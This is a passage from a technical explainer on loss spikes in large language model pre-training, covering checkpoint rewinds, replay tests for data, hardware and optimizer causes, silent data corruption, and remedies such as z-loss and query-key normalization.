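Some K2-Horizon branches ended too soon to show even a quick recovery. In one replay from step 199,500, the loss rose above 9 at step 199,540, and the run stopped at step 199,543. BLOOM's loss took 200 steps to recover from its only spike, so three steps are too few to tell whether the loss in this replay would have recovered.

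Runs that continued through loss spikes give some idea of what might have happened in other runs without a rewind. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes models trained on biological sequences, molecular structures and ordinary text, a total of 304 billion tokens in about 36,400 steps. The loss spiked several times and always recovered within a small number of steps without intervention. The researchers compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data and found no meaningful damage. Rewinding in these cases would have discarded training for no clear benefit.

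The loss of the chemistry models in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* did not recover when training continued after a spike. The researchers compared a run that spiked with one that didn't, but the second run also used a different network design and optimizer settings. The comparison therefore shows that the new design trained better, but not what a rewind alone would have achieved.

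These results are consistent because the spikes were different. *LLM360 K2* suggests why duration might matter. Short spikes usually come with very large gradients, which clipping scales down, so they may do little damage to the model. In a spike of more than 100 steps, some gradients are small enough that clipping does not limit them. The team found the long spikes destructive in its evaluations.

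The spikes that remain in a finished model's history provide little information about the discarded ones. The poor state of the model at the end of a discarded branch also can't prove that the rewind was necessary, because the team stopped the branch before the model had much time to improve.

The K2-65B checkpoints come closest to providing the missing comparison. For every checkpoint from the two spike branches, LLM360 also published the normal run's checkpoint from the same point in training. The first branch shows that a spike can last for more than 130 billion tokens, but the branch ended little more than halfway through the main stage, so nobody knows whether the model would have caught up by the end.

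A team could learn more by continuing both branches, as suggested earlier. For the large K2-Horizon model, running the spiked branch for another 5,000 steps would have taken 168 billion tokens, about 1.1% of pre-training and only slightly more than the deepest rollback took. The result would apply to one spike, and small rounding differences could change it on another attempt, so a reliable estimate would need many pairs of branches. Running that many would be practical with smaller models, but their spikes may not behave like those of a model with 375 billion parameters.

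## Testing whether data, hardware or the model's state caused the spike

After a successful rewind, a team can still investigate the spike if it has kept the checkpoint and a record of the batches. It can rerun the steps around the spike on spare machines, changing one thing at a time. The main possible causes are the data, the hardware and the model's state, meaning its weights and the optimizer's averages.

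### Four replay tests

| Test | If the loss spikes again | If the loss stays normal |
|---|---|---|
| Same batches, same checkpoint | A one-off hardware error is unlikely | The spike depended on rounding or a one-off hardware error |
| Same batches, another checkpoint | The data can cause a spike in more than one state | The data can't cause the spike by itself |
| Other batches, same checkpoint | The state was probably unstable before the suspect data arrived | The spike needed the suspect batches, or at least their order |
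| Same step, other machines | A faulty machine is unlikely | One of the original machines may be faulty |

The tests are most useful in combination. If the text would cause a spike in any model, the spike occurs from both checkpoints. If the model is already unstable, it spikes from the original checkpoint with any batches. If the spike depends on both a particular state and particular text, it returns only when the team trains from the original checkpoint on the original batches.

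The second checkpoint should come from a nearby point in training, with the same learning rate. A model from much later may have learned to predict the suspect text, so a smooth replay from there is weak evidence about what caused the original spike. Something close to this test happened by accident in the large *K2-Horizon* run, where a spike kept recurring after restarts from one checkpoint but vanished when training restarted from an earlier one and went through the same steps.

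When testing other batches from the same checkpoint, engineers should replace the suspect batches rather than remove them, so that every later batch stays at the same training step.

If replacing the batches prevents the spike, engineers can search for the one responsible. Suppose the spike comes 100 steps after the checkpoint. Batches from after the spike can't have caused it, which leaves about 100 candidates. The engineers replace half of them and replay, then repeat the process on whichever half contains the responsible batch. Since $2^7 = 128$, seven replays are enough. If each lasts 150 steps, the search takes 1,050 steps, a quarter of the number discarded in the K2-Horizon run's deepest rollback. If replacing either half alone prevents the spike, no single batch was responsible.

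This search needs a deterministic run or several repeats of every replay, because a replay that avoids the spike by chance could send the search in the wrong direction. For the hardware test, the replacement machines should be of the same type as the originals, because a different GPU model may round differently, which could also affect the result. If the spike returns several times on the old machines and never on the new ones, that is good evidence of a hardware fault.

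### PaLM's batches from other checkpoints

Google's engineers trained PaLM on the suspect batches again, starting from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not return. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* describes this experiment and concludes that problematic training examples alone can't explain the spikes. Bekman and Foreman's guide, *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, classifies the spikes under a "bad" combination of a data batch and the model's parameter state.

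More than one result supports this conclusion. When the engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped the suspect data, the run continued normally, so the model's state at that checkpoint was not enough by itself to cause a spike. The same data caused no spikes when training started from other checkpoints. The original combination of state and data would probably have caused another spike, since PaLM's restarts were deterministic, according to Teague's notes.

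Skipping data is the weakest part of the argument, because it also moved all the later data earlier in training. The replays from other checkpoints avoid this weakness, but they only rule out text that harms PaLM at any stage. They don't show what was unusual about the model's state when the loss spiked, or whether the problem was in its weights or the optimizer's averages.

To test whether the weights or the optimizer's averages caused the spike, the team could load the weights from the original checkpoint with the averages from another one, and then do the reverse. If the spike recurred only with the original checkpoint's averages, resetting them might be enough, and the engineers could keep the trained weights. However, the averages in a mixed checkpoint describe gradients from a different set of weights, so a new spike would not necessarily have the same cause as the old one.

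### Skipping batches in a small model

Skipping was much less effective in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, which studied fast spikes, where the loss jumps and then recovers, in a model with 162 million parameters. The experiment used the skipping rule described in the first section, which AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested in 2024, with its limit of 7 standard deviations over 1,000 steps. If the noise followed a bell curve, the loss would rise that far above the average about once in 800 billion steps, so the rule should almost never skip an ordinary batch. The researchers also returned the optimizer to an earlier state after each skip, but the next spike came only a few steps later.

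They also tracked the model's logits, the scores it gives to the tokens in its vocabulary before converting those scores into probabilities. During each spike, the average logit swung sharply, and these swings continued after the skips. A second run with the same settings but a different random seed had neither swings nor spikes. A new seed normally changes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so this comparison doesn't show which mattered.

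A stronger comparison kept the seed and changed the network. The researchers trained five pairs of models, and in each pair only one model had adjustable scales in its normalization layers. All five models without these scales had fast spikes, while all five with them trained smoothly. If the seed also fixed the order of the data, as it usually does, both models in a pair read the same batches, and the text that accompanied spikes in one did not cause spikes in the other.

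PaLM trained for about three days on average between spikes, so skipping batches helped it far more than it helped the small model. One reason may be that Google's engineers went back about 100 steps, to before the trouble had developed. The small model may also have been so unstable that almost any batch could set off the next spike. In that case, skipping a batch would only have changed when a spike came.

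The researchers made their models unstable on purpose by raising the learning rate. In their token experiment, which used a model of the same size, the peak rate was 0.15. The K2 Team found that the best learning rate falls with the square root of the number of parameters. Its formula gives about 0.002 to 0.003 for a model this small, so the experiment's rate was more than 50 times higher than normal. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may not fully transfer to spikes that arise naturally in larger models.

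The experiment shows that a model's state can cause spikes and that skipping can fail for this reason, but not how often this happens in a run with hundreds of billions of parameters and an ordinary learning rate. The best evidence on that comes from the large runs themselves, such as PaLM's replays.

### How much depends on single tokens

The same researchers found that a small number of tokens, each with a loss above 100, accounted for most of the jump in loss during the spikes. If 0.2% of the tokens in a batch have a loss of 100, they add 0.2 to the batch's average, even if the loss on every other token is unchanged. The researchers flagged outliers by comparing each token's loss with those of the previous 256 steps. Leaving out as little as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes but made the model learn less well (see the section on replays).

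To find out why the losses were so high, they took the model at the peak of a spike and tested it on validation text. The worst prediction came in a passage about a war commemoration. After "The Command", the model had to predict the token "ery" to complete the word "Commandery". It gave the unrelated token "ible" a logit of 782 instead. With logits $z_j$, the loss is

$$L = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_{\text{target}}$$

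When one logit is far above all the others, the first term nearly equals that logit. The loss was 610, so the logit of the correct token must have been about 172.

The researchers then replaced "Command", the last token before the prediction, with a comma. The largest logit dropped to 95 and the loss to 12.7. The standard deviation of the logits across the vocabulary fell from 122 to about 7, a typical value for this model when it isn't spiking.

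The new loss is still high. Guessing evenly among the 50,260 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8. But "ery" makes no sense after a comma, so even a good model should give it a very low probability. The comma brought the logits back to their normal range without helping the model predict the right token.

This result makes it hard to blame the text. The model produced the extreme logits on validation text, which it had not trained on, so something was wrong with its weights at that moment, whatever had set off the spike. The target token caused no problem after a comma, and several other replacements, including a single space, also helped. The researchers found no pattern in the changes that worked, so they could not use them to build a filter for a real training run.

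### Cases where teams blamed the data

Other teams examined the batches around their spikes and found obviously unusual text. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model for programming that the software company JetBrains trained on about 10.6 trillion tokens. Its loss spiked twice at the very beginning of training. The team traced both spikes to data with very little variety, such as a sequence of 8,192 tokens that were all the same. It then removed every sample with fewer than 82 different tokens, 1% of the sequence length.

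The spikes came early, so a slow build-up in the weights is unlikely to have caused them. It is less clear that they were harmful, or even that the loss went up. Elsewhere in their report, Kojic and colleagues link the same kind of text to periodic drops in the loss. A model that has learned to copy can predict a repeated token almost perfectly, which a new model may not be able to do.

A second pattern in the same run shows how timing alone can identify data as the cause. Some documents were so repetitive that cutting them into pieces of 8,192 tokens produced exact duplicates. The program sorted the samples by a code computed from their tokens, so identical samples ended up side by side, at about the same position in each file. Each phase of training read 16 such files, and the loss had 16 regular dips. An unstable model or a faulty processor would be unlikely to produce dips that matched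 the layout of the files so closely. The dips were small and had no measurable effect on training, so the team left the duplicates in.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its OLMo 2 models, has stronger evidence that data can contribute to harmful spikes. An earlier OLMo model's loss spiked often, and its gradient norm spiked even more often. When the team inspected the batches involved, it found many long sequences of repeated n-grams (short runs of tokens). But the link was inconsistent. The same sequence could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or in one order of the data but not after reshuffling. The team also found the same sequences in batches that hadn't caused a spike.

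For this reason, finding repeated text in a spike's batch proves little on its own, so the team compared a run that ignored such sequences with one that did not. Ignoring them eliminated many of the gradient spikes, but not all. It had no effect on the slow growth of the gradient norm over the run, which the team had linked to increasingly frequent spikes. For OLMo 2, the team removed all documents that repeated an n-gram of 1 to 13 tokens 32 times or more, and the training program excluded any remaining cases from the loss.

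The filter and the token experiment on the small model both exclude some tokens from the loss. But the OLMo team chose tokens for being repetitive, before the model had made any predictions, while the other researchers chose the tokens the model predicted worst. Filtering by repetition therefore excludes fewer tokens that are useful to learn from.

Repeated text could produce large gradients because its tokens all push the weights in the same direction. Suppose each token contributes a gradient of length 1. If the directions are unrelated, the contributions of $n$ tokens mostly cancel and their sum has a length of about $\sqrt n$. If the directions are identical, the length is $n$. Mellum 2's first batches had 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens each. The sum over varied text would have a length of about

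$$\sqrt{2048 \times 8192} = 4096$$

while a single sequence of one repeated token could contribute up to 8,192, twice as much as the rest of the batch. Real gradients are never completely unrelated or identical, and they become small once the model predicts the repetition well. This may be why the same sequence can be harmful at one stage of training and harmless at another.

*OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small model trained on about 400 billion tokens, contains a weaker case. The training program clipped gradients above a norm of 1 and skipped five updates whenever the norm exceeded 5. The norm exceeded 5 twice in about 81,000 steps, reaching 5.78 and 6.88. After the warmup, clipping took effect on only 0.16% of steps, always for a single step with immediate recovery. The team considers this consistent with batches that contain few different tokens. Isolated events fit unusual batches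 better than an unstable model, which would tend to produce several in a row. The team could check this explanation by training on the same batches again from another checkpoint.

### Silent hardware corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when a processor produces a wrong result without reporting an error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that it disrupted Google's Gemini training about every one to two weeks and that Meta had six incidents in a 54-day run. At Meta's rate, a two-month run like PaLM's would have six or seven incidents. PaLM had about 20 spikes, so corruption could explain some of them at most, although PaLM ran on different hardware from Meta's.

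A single wrong bit can change a number enormously. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, show that if bit $j$ of a bf16 number's exponent, counting from zero, flips from 0 to 1, it multiplies the number by

$$2^{2^j}$$

as long as the result stays finite. If bit 4 flips in this way, a gradient of 0.000001 becomes 65,536 times larger, or about 0.066. A flip from 1 to 0 shrinks the number by the same factor, which usually does little damage. Small gradients have more zeros in their exponents, so they are especially vulnerable.

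Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits during matrix multiplications on a single GPU. They made training deterministic, so any difference from a normal run had to come from the fault. Errors in the forward pass, which computes the predictions, caused only small, brief spikes in the loss. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, were much more harmful. The gradient norm was normally about 2, but some faults raised it to as much as $10^{19}$ or to infinity.

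Clipping prevented the worst damage but failed unexpectedly when the gradient's norm was infinite. Clipping multiplies the gradient by the threshold divided by the norm, so an infinite norm reduced the gradient to zero. The model learned nothing from the batch, but Adam still moved every weight using its average of earlier gradients. In a large cluster, one faulty processor could cancel the work of thousands of others on a batch this way, although the researchers did not test this.

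The main experiment trained models of three sizes for 10,000 steps. A fault began every 100 steps on average and lasted one to five steps. In some runs, the program checked for a sudden change in the size of the updates and repeated the latest step whenever it found one. The table shows the final loss on evaluation text.

| Parameters | No faults | Faults | Faults, with suspicious steps repeated |
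|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The faults set training back by about 3,000 to 4,000 steps in total, or 30 to 40 steps each. Checking for them slowed training by about 1% or less. These fault rates are far higher than in real clusters, and the researchers describe them as a stress test. They also switched the faults off while repeating a step, so the second result was correct. A real fault might return if the same processor repeats the step under the same conditions, so repeating it on another machine is a safer test.

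Repeating a step is the easiest replay test, because it needs no old checkpoint if the program repeats the step before changing the weights. With the same weights and data, a working processor should get the same result, apart from rounding. A fault that multiplies a gradient by thousands is easy to distinguish from rounding, but a small corruption could go unnoticed.

The test also has to start from a checkpoint saved before the fault and repeat the steps before the loss rose, using other machines. In these experiments, the size of the updates jumped as soon as the fault began, but the loss rose gradually afterwards. If engineers repeat only the step with the highest loss, or start from a checkpoint that already contains the damage, the loss will be high again on any machine. They could then wrongly rule out the hardware and blame the model's state.

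A normal loss doesn't rule out corruption either. Xia and colleagues injected errors into models with 124 million and 135 million parameters and compared the largest change in loss with the change that remained at the end. Errors in the vectors that the attention layers use to compare tokens barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest lasting change. Errors in several other parts of the network caused much bigger jumps that faded as training continued.

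*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes experiments on real faulty machines. Loss spiked in some fine-tuning runs but in no pre-training runs. The researchers suggest that their pre-training runs may have been too short or their models too small. They also had few faulty machines to test, because manufacturers filter most of them out. The experiments show that silent data corruption can cause loss spikes on real hardware, but not that it causes many of the spikes in large pre-training runs.

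## Causes in the optimizer, the network and the number format

If the replay tests rule out the data and the hardware, the fault probably lies in the weights or in the optimizer's averages. Researchers have proposed several ways such a fault could develop, some taking fewer than a hundred steps and others hundreds of thousands. How long the fault takes to develop largely determines whether going back to a recent checkpoint can help.

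### When the second-moment estimate lags behind the gradients

Adam divides each update by $\sqrt{v}$, so it takes relatively large steps for weights whose recent gradients were small. If those gradients suddenly grow, the second-moment estimate $v$ needs time to catch up. Suppose the squared gradient of a weight rises from $a$ to $b$ and stays there. After $n$ steps, the estimate is

$$v_n = b - (b-a)\,\beta_2^{\,n}$$

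It has covered half the change when $\beta_2^{\,n} = \tfrac12$, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln \beta_2}$$

This is about 14 steps for $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and about 693 for $\beta_2 = 0.999$. In the meantime, the updates can be too large. The table shows their size, as a multiple of the learning rate, for a weight whose gradient rises from 0.001 to 0.1 and stays there, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$.

| Steps since the rise | $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | $\beta_2 = 0.999$ |
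|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Each update stays within roughly one learning rate only while gradients change slowly. A single outlier gradient instead makes later updates too small, as in the *SPAM* simulation.

Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, looked for this lag in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The largest had about 1 billion parameters. For each layer, they compared the squared gradients with Adam's estimates:

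$$\mathrm{RMS}_t = \sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\!\left(\frac{g_t^2}{v_t}\right)}$$

The ratio stays near 1 while the estimates are accurate and rises when they are too low. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came 1 to 8 steps after the ratio jumped in the layer that first turns image patches into lists of numbers. The researchers estimated a 1% probability that a spike would follow such a jump by chance. They found no such relationship in the other transformer layers, so averaging the ratio over the whole network could easily have hidden the jumps.

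Spikes became more common with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates. Lowering $\beta_2$ removed them, though lowering it too far slowed learning. Dividing a layer's learning rate by the ratio whenever the ratio exceeded 1 also stopped the spikes in the largest model and gave better accuracy than ordinary gradient clipping.

The lag explains instability less completely in large language models. OPT-175B and K2-Horizon were unstable even with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which keeps the lag short, and lowering $\beta_2$ to that value did not help BigScience's 104-billion-parameter trials. The CLIP models also trained without gradient clipping by default, unlike most large language models.

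If the lag does cause a spike, how far back a team should rewind depends partly on the decay rate, $\beta_2$. The estimate can fall by at most a factor of $\beta_2$ per step, so the estimate in a checkpoint from $n$ steps earlier is at most $\beta_2^{-n}$ times higher. For a rewind of 100 steps, about the length of PaLM's, that limit is 169 times with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 1.1 times with $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The rewind could therefore restore a high enough estimate in the first case but would barely raise it in the second. Even a restored estimate will fall again if the replay produces the same small gradients. Skipping data could then help by removing the batch that made the gradients rise suddenly.

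### Updates that no longer point downhill

Each weight moves only a short distance per step, but a large model has very many weights. If all of OPT-175B's 175 billion weights moved by its peak learning rate of 0.00012, the total distance would be about 50. For an update $\Delta$, the loss changes by approximately

$$L(\theta+\Delta) - L(\theta) \approx g^\top\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

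The first term is negative if the update points downhill. In the second term, $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in each direction. If the loss curves upward along the update, this term is positive and grows with the square of the update's length.

*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog et al., 2023) argues that Adam can enter a state in which its updates are large but almost uncorrelated with the downhill direction. The first-order decrease in loss is then close to zero, so it doesn't offset the increase from upward curvature. According to the paper, this should happen mostly in deep networks trained with large batches.

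"A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning" was written by researchers at Meta AI, several of whom, including Susan Zhang and Stephen Roller, had also trained OPT-175B. It uses evidence from training runs of models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. In the early layers, gradients and second-moment estimates could fall to almost zero and then jump when a large gradient arrived. The CLIP models, which are less than 1/500 the size of the largest of these models, showed a similar pattern. However, observing the pattern before a divergence is weaker evidence of its cause than preventing the divergence by changing the optimizer.

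### Curvature after Adam's rescaling

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, explain how a low second-moment estimate can turn into a spike. The simplest case is a single weight $\theta$ with the loss $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t$$

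If $\eta\lambda$ is 2.1, a weight at 1 moves to $-1.1$, then to 1.21, and so on, always landing farther from the minimum at zero. Training is stable only if $\eta\lambda$ is below 2. With Adam, the learning rate is effectively $\eta/\sqrt v$, and the average over past gradients raises the limit:

$$\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt v} < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the first fraction is 1/19, so training becomes unstable when $\eta\lambda/\sqrt v$ exceeds 38. For a network with many weights, the researchers combine the same factors into a rescaled Hessian, called the preconditioned Hessian:

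$$\hat H = \frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\,\operatorname{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}\right)H, \qquad \lambda_{\max}(\hat H) < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, which is the greatest curvature in any direction after rescaling. The formula leaves out Adam's early correction, which has little effect after the first few dozen steps.

As the gradients shrink during successful training, $v$ shrinks too, and the rescaled curvature rises. A run can therefore become unstable even if neither the learning rate nor the shape of the loss changes. Bai and colleagues demonstrated this on the one-weight loss with $\beta_2 = 0.99$. The loss fell steadily until step 782, when the rescaled curvature crossed the limit. The gradient was then only about $10^{-15}$, while $\sqrt v$ was about 0.1. The gradient began to grow but was still far too small to affect $v$, which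 kept falling by about 1% per step.

This went on until step 845, by which time the rescaled curvature was more than a third above the limit. The gradient then became large enough to raise $v$, the curvature dropped back below the limit, and the loss recovered. With $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, the estimate reacted almost immediately, and the loss oscillated only slightly.

In a real network, crossing the limit in one direction is not enough to raise the loss, because it can still be falling in other directions. The researchers therefore measured the curvature along the gradient:

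$$\lambda_{\text{grad}} = \frac{g^\top \hat H g}{\|g\|^2}$$

In a small two-layer network, $\lambda_{\max}$ exceeded the limit at ten steps, but there were only seven spikes, all when $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ also exceeded it. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* reports a similar result for plain gradient descent on a small transformer, where training didn't diverge even though several eigenvalues were 5% to 14% above the limit.

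Bai and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters on artificial reasoning problems, and its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, the second-moment estimates in parts of the network shrank at each step to 0.999003 times their previous value. This factor is almost exactly $\beta_2$, so new gradients were adding almost nothing to the estimates. The curvature along the gradient stayed above the limit for three steps in a row at all seven spikes and at no other time. In a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens, lowering $\beta_2$ reduced the number of spikes.

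The researchers proved their theory only for a single weight, and they think the shape of the loss contributes to spikes in large models, alongside Adam's rescaling. Measuring the curvature takes a great deal of compute beyond about 200 million parameters. In a production run, an engineer could more easily log each layer's second-moment estimates and look for one that falls at nearly the rate $\beta_2$.

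On this account, a spike corrects its own cause by raising $v$. Rewinding to just before the spike restores the low $v$, so the spike is likely to return unless the replay goes differently. Letting a short spike run might leave the model more stable than rewinding would. This could not help with the spikes described in earlier sections that damaged models, because the weights may have moved too far before $v$ rose enough.

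Lowering the learning rate may only delay the instability. If engineers halve it, $v$ can fall to a quarter of its previous value before the run reaches the limit again. If $v$ decays as fast as possible, this takes 27 steps with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and about 1,390 with 0.999. Bai and colleagues prove that in the one-weight case, even a steadily declining learning rate doesn't prevent the instability if $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1. In a language model, differences between batches usually keep the gradients well above zero, so a lower rate could delay the instability for much longer.

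### Growing attention logits

An attention layer compares each token's query vector $q$, a row of the matrix $Q$, with the key vectors $k$ of earlier tokens, which are rows of $K$. For vectors of $d$ numbers, the usual formula gives each pair a score called an attention logit:

$$a = \frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt d}$$

A softmax function then turns the logits into weights that add up to 1. Two earlier tokens whose logits differ by 1 receive weights of 73% and 27%. If training makes all queries and keys five times larger, the difference grows to 25, and the smaller weight falls to about one part in 70 billion.

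The layer then has trouble learning, because the gradient that reaches the logits is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one of the two weights, and this factor shrinks from about 0.2 to almost zero. A small relative change in the queries may also reverse which logit is larger and move nearly all the attention from one token to the other, which can change the layer's output abruptly.

Query-key normalization prevents this by rescaling both vectors before the comparison:

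$$\hat q = \gamma_q\,\frac{q}{\mathrm{RMS}(q)}, \qquad \hat k = \gamma_k\,\frac{k}{\mathrm{RMS}(k)}$$

$\mathrm{RMS}$ is the root mean square of the numbers in a vector, and $\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_k$ are learned scales. If the scales equal 1, each normalized vector has a geometric length of $\sqrt d$, so no logit can exceed $\sqrt d$, which is about 11 when $d = 128$. The logits can still grow if the scales grow, but making the queries and keys larger no longer affects the logits.

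In the 104-billion-parameter trials, BigScience's engineers divided $Q$ and $K$ before multiplying them. This leaves the logits unchanged, so its failure to prevent the divergence doesn't rule out growing attention logits as a cause.

The strongest evidence that attention logits matter at scale comes from image models. Dehghani and colleagues used query-key normalization in 2023 when they scaled vision transformers to 22 billion parameters. Wortsman and colleagues describe the instability in that project as a slow divergence, unlike the fast spikes in their own CLIP models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, also normalizes queries and keys in its V4 language models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. This shows that the method works in a production run, but not that the run would have diverged without it.

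Activations other than attention logits can also grow too large. Wortsman and colleagues trained a CLIP model in simulated 8-bit arithmetic, and it diverged even with query-key normalization. The model trained successfully when they multiplied the output of every attention and feed-forward block by learned scales that started at zero, which kept activations small throughout the network.

If attention logits have grown over tens of thousands of steps, rewinding a few hundred steps hardly reduces them. The same weights and learning rate would make them grow again, and the loss would probably spike again at about the same step. A team would have to return to a checkpoint from before most of the growth and change whatever was causing it.

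### Output logits and lost precision

The last layer of a language model computes one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The logits are $z = Eh$, where $h$ is a vector and $E$ is a matrix with one row per token. Adding the same number to all the logits should have no effect, because the model's probabilities depend only on the differences between them.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* explains why the logits can drift together during training. The gradient for row $i$ of the output matrix is $(p_i - y_i)\,h$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$, $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and $h$ is the hidden state that the matrix multiplies. The $p_i$ and the $y_i$ each sum to 1, so the gradients of all rows sum to zero and plain gradient descent leaves the average row unchanged.

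Adam upsets this balance by dividing the gradients by different amounts. Suppose the gradients for three tokens are 0.2, $-0.1$ and $-0.1$, and the values of $\sqrt v$ are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, the last being small because the third token is rare. Dividing gives 1, $-1$ and $-10$, which no longer sum to zero. The average row therefore moves, and over many steps this can shift all the logits far from zero.

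The shift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but the gaps between bf16 numbers grow with their size and reach 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. Suppose two tokens have logits of 0 and 1, which give probabilities of 27% and 73%. If both logits shift down by 1,025, they become $-1025$ and $-1024$, which bf16 rounds to the same number. Both probabilities then become 50%, and no later calculation can recover the difference.

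The researchers tested this on 28-million-parameter models, each trained on 16 billion tokens (about 122,000 steps), and varied only the precision of the output layer. Fp32 was the most precise setting. The usual mixed setting stores the weights in fp32 but multiplies in bf16, and the least precise one also stores the weights and optimizer state in bf16. The table shows how many of five runs had a "time-bomb spike", a late rise in evaluation loss that doesn't recover.

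| Peak learning rate | Fp32 | Mixed | Bf16 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Not tested | Not tested | 0 of 5 |
| 0.003 | Not tested | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.01 | Not tested | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.03 | Not tested | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At the highest learning rate, the logits grew in the same way in the fp32 runs, but those runs had enough precision in the output layer and stayed stable. This is strong evidence that logit growth alone did not cause the failures. The researchers recomputed the bf16 logits in fp32 from the same inputs to measure the rounding error, which grew before each failure.

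The failures can take a long time to appear. The researchers also trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, or about 730,000 steps. Two runs with different learning rates had almost identical loss curves for most of training. Then the evaluation loss of the run with the higher rate began to rise steadily. Shorter runs of the small models ended before any serious trouble appeared, so a short trial can make an unstable configuration look safe.

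They tested three remedies that keep the output layer in mixed precision. One is z-loss, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + 10^{-4}\,(\log Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

If $\log Z$ starts at zero and every logit shifts by 10, the penalty is 0.01, but after a shift of 1,025 it is about 105. The second remedy, $\mu$-centering, subtracts the average row from the matrix after each step. The third replaces the output layer's Adam optimizer with SGD with momentum, which adds up past gradients without dividing them by $\sqrt v$, so the average row stays in place. All three prevented the time-bomb spikes in the small models at a learning rate of 0.1 and kept the rounding error low.

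The researchers also compared the remedies on 404-million-parameter models without adjustable normalization scales, the kind of model that had fast spikes in the batch-skipping experiment. The table shows the final evaluation loss at three learning rates. An asterisk marks runs that spiked and did not recover.

| Method | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW throughout | 3.30 | 11.01* | 28.24* |
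| $\mu$-centering | 3.17 | 5.14* | 7.12* |
| Z-loss | 3.16 | 3.29 | 6.59* |
| SGD with momentum in the output layer | 3.19 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

SGD with momentum was the most robust remedy at extreme learning rates, although z-loss was slightly better at the lowest of the three rates. SGD needed a high momentum of 0.99 and learned noticeably more slowly than the other remedies when the output layer used only bf16.

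It is uncertain how often output-logit drift ends a production run. The K2 Team's formula from the previous section gives an ordinary learning rate of about 0.005 to 0.007 for a model with 28 million parameters, and none of the mixed-precision runs failed at 0.01 or below. The experiments also left out weight decay, which most large runs use and which delays this kind of failure. However, production runs can last longer, which gives the logits more time to drift.

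Google's engineers introduced z-loss with PaLM after they noticed the output logits diverging. PaLM still had about 20 loss spikes, so logit drift probably didn't cause all of them. Marin's recipe for a 535-billion-parameter model also includes z-loss. Removing it made results substantially worse in Marin's tests, but those tests used much smaller models.

A short rewind does almost nothing about this drift. The large K2-Horizon model's deepest rollback was 4,217 steps, which is less than 1% of the drift's duration if the logits have been drifting for 700,000 steps. The replayed run drifts as far by about the same step, and skipping data doesn't help because ordinary text causes the drift. A lower learning rate slows it, which could be enough to finish a run that is already near its end.

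### Outliers and routing in mixture-of-experts models

The report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another cause, seen in DeepSeek's two V4 mixture-of-experts models, which have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. The engineers found that loss spikes consistently came with outliers, or abnormally large numbers, in the expert layers, and that routing appeared to make these outliers worse.

This could happen if an expert produces a very large output, which changes the input to the routers in later layers. The routers then send tokens to experts that have rarely handled similar ones. These experts produce poor outputs and receive large gradients, and the resulting updates create more outliers at the next step. As described earlier, wide spikes disrupted the router in Ling-Plus. In DeepSeek's account, the router also helps the spike grow.

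DeepSeek's engineers used two measures to break this cycle. The experts use SwiGLU, which multiplies a gate value by a linear value. The engineers restricted the linear value to between $-10$ and 10 and capped the gate at 10, so the product cannot exceed about 100. Without these limits, a gate and a linear value of 1,000 each would give about a million. The engineers applied the limits throughout the training of both models and report that the outliers disappeared with no loss in performance.

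The other measure, Anticipatory Routing, uses an older copy of the model's weights to choose the experts. At step $t$, a layer's output for a token $x$ is roughly

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, R(x;\,\theta_{t-\Delta t})} w_i\, f_i(x;\theta_t)$$

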